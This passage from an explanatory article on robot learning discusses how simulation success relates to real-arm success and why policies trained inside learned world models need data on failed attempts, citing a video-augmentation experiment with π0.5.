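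The simulator gap also varies in size. In the experiment that included real demonstrations in the loss, success on the real arm generally rose with success in simulation, though the correlation was imperfect. A team can therefore use the simulator to decide roughly when to stop training, and save attempts on the real arm for the final tests.

### Practice inside a learned world model

A learned world model would remove the need to build a simulator by hand. It is a network that predicts what the camera will show after a given action, so that a policy can practice inside its predictions. The network can learn from any video with recorded actions, including video of cloth or liquids.

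However, the accuracy of a world model's predictions depends on the recordings it was trained on. A policy trained to maximize reward on those predictions will tend to find actions whose results the model gets wrong, much as offline Q-learning overestimates the value of actions that nobody took. If the model was trained only on successful demonstrations, its data doesn't show a cup slipping out of the gripper, so its predictions of what happens next would have no basis in the data. The agent's own attempts are supposed to cover these states.

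Realistic images alone don't solve this. Shi and colleagues used Cosmos-Transfer, a video-generating model from NVIDIA, to make 1,000 altered versions of their real recordings that changed the visual appearance but kept the original actions. Trained to imitate these, π0.5 succeeded on the bowl task 67.2% of the time, no better than the 71.9% it reached with the real recordings alone. To be useful for practice, a world model has to predict the results of actions that the expert didn't take, and failed attempts, such as the roughly 16,000 in DROID, show some of those results.
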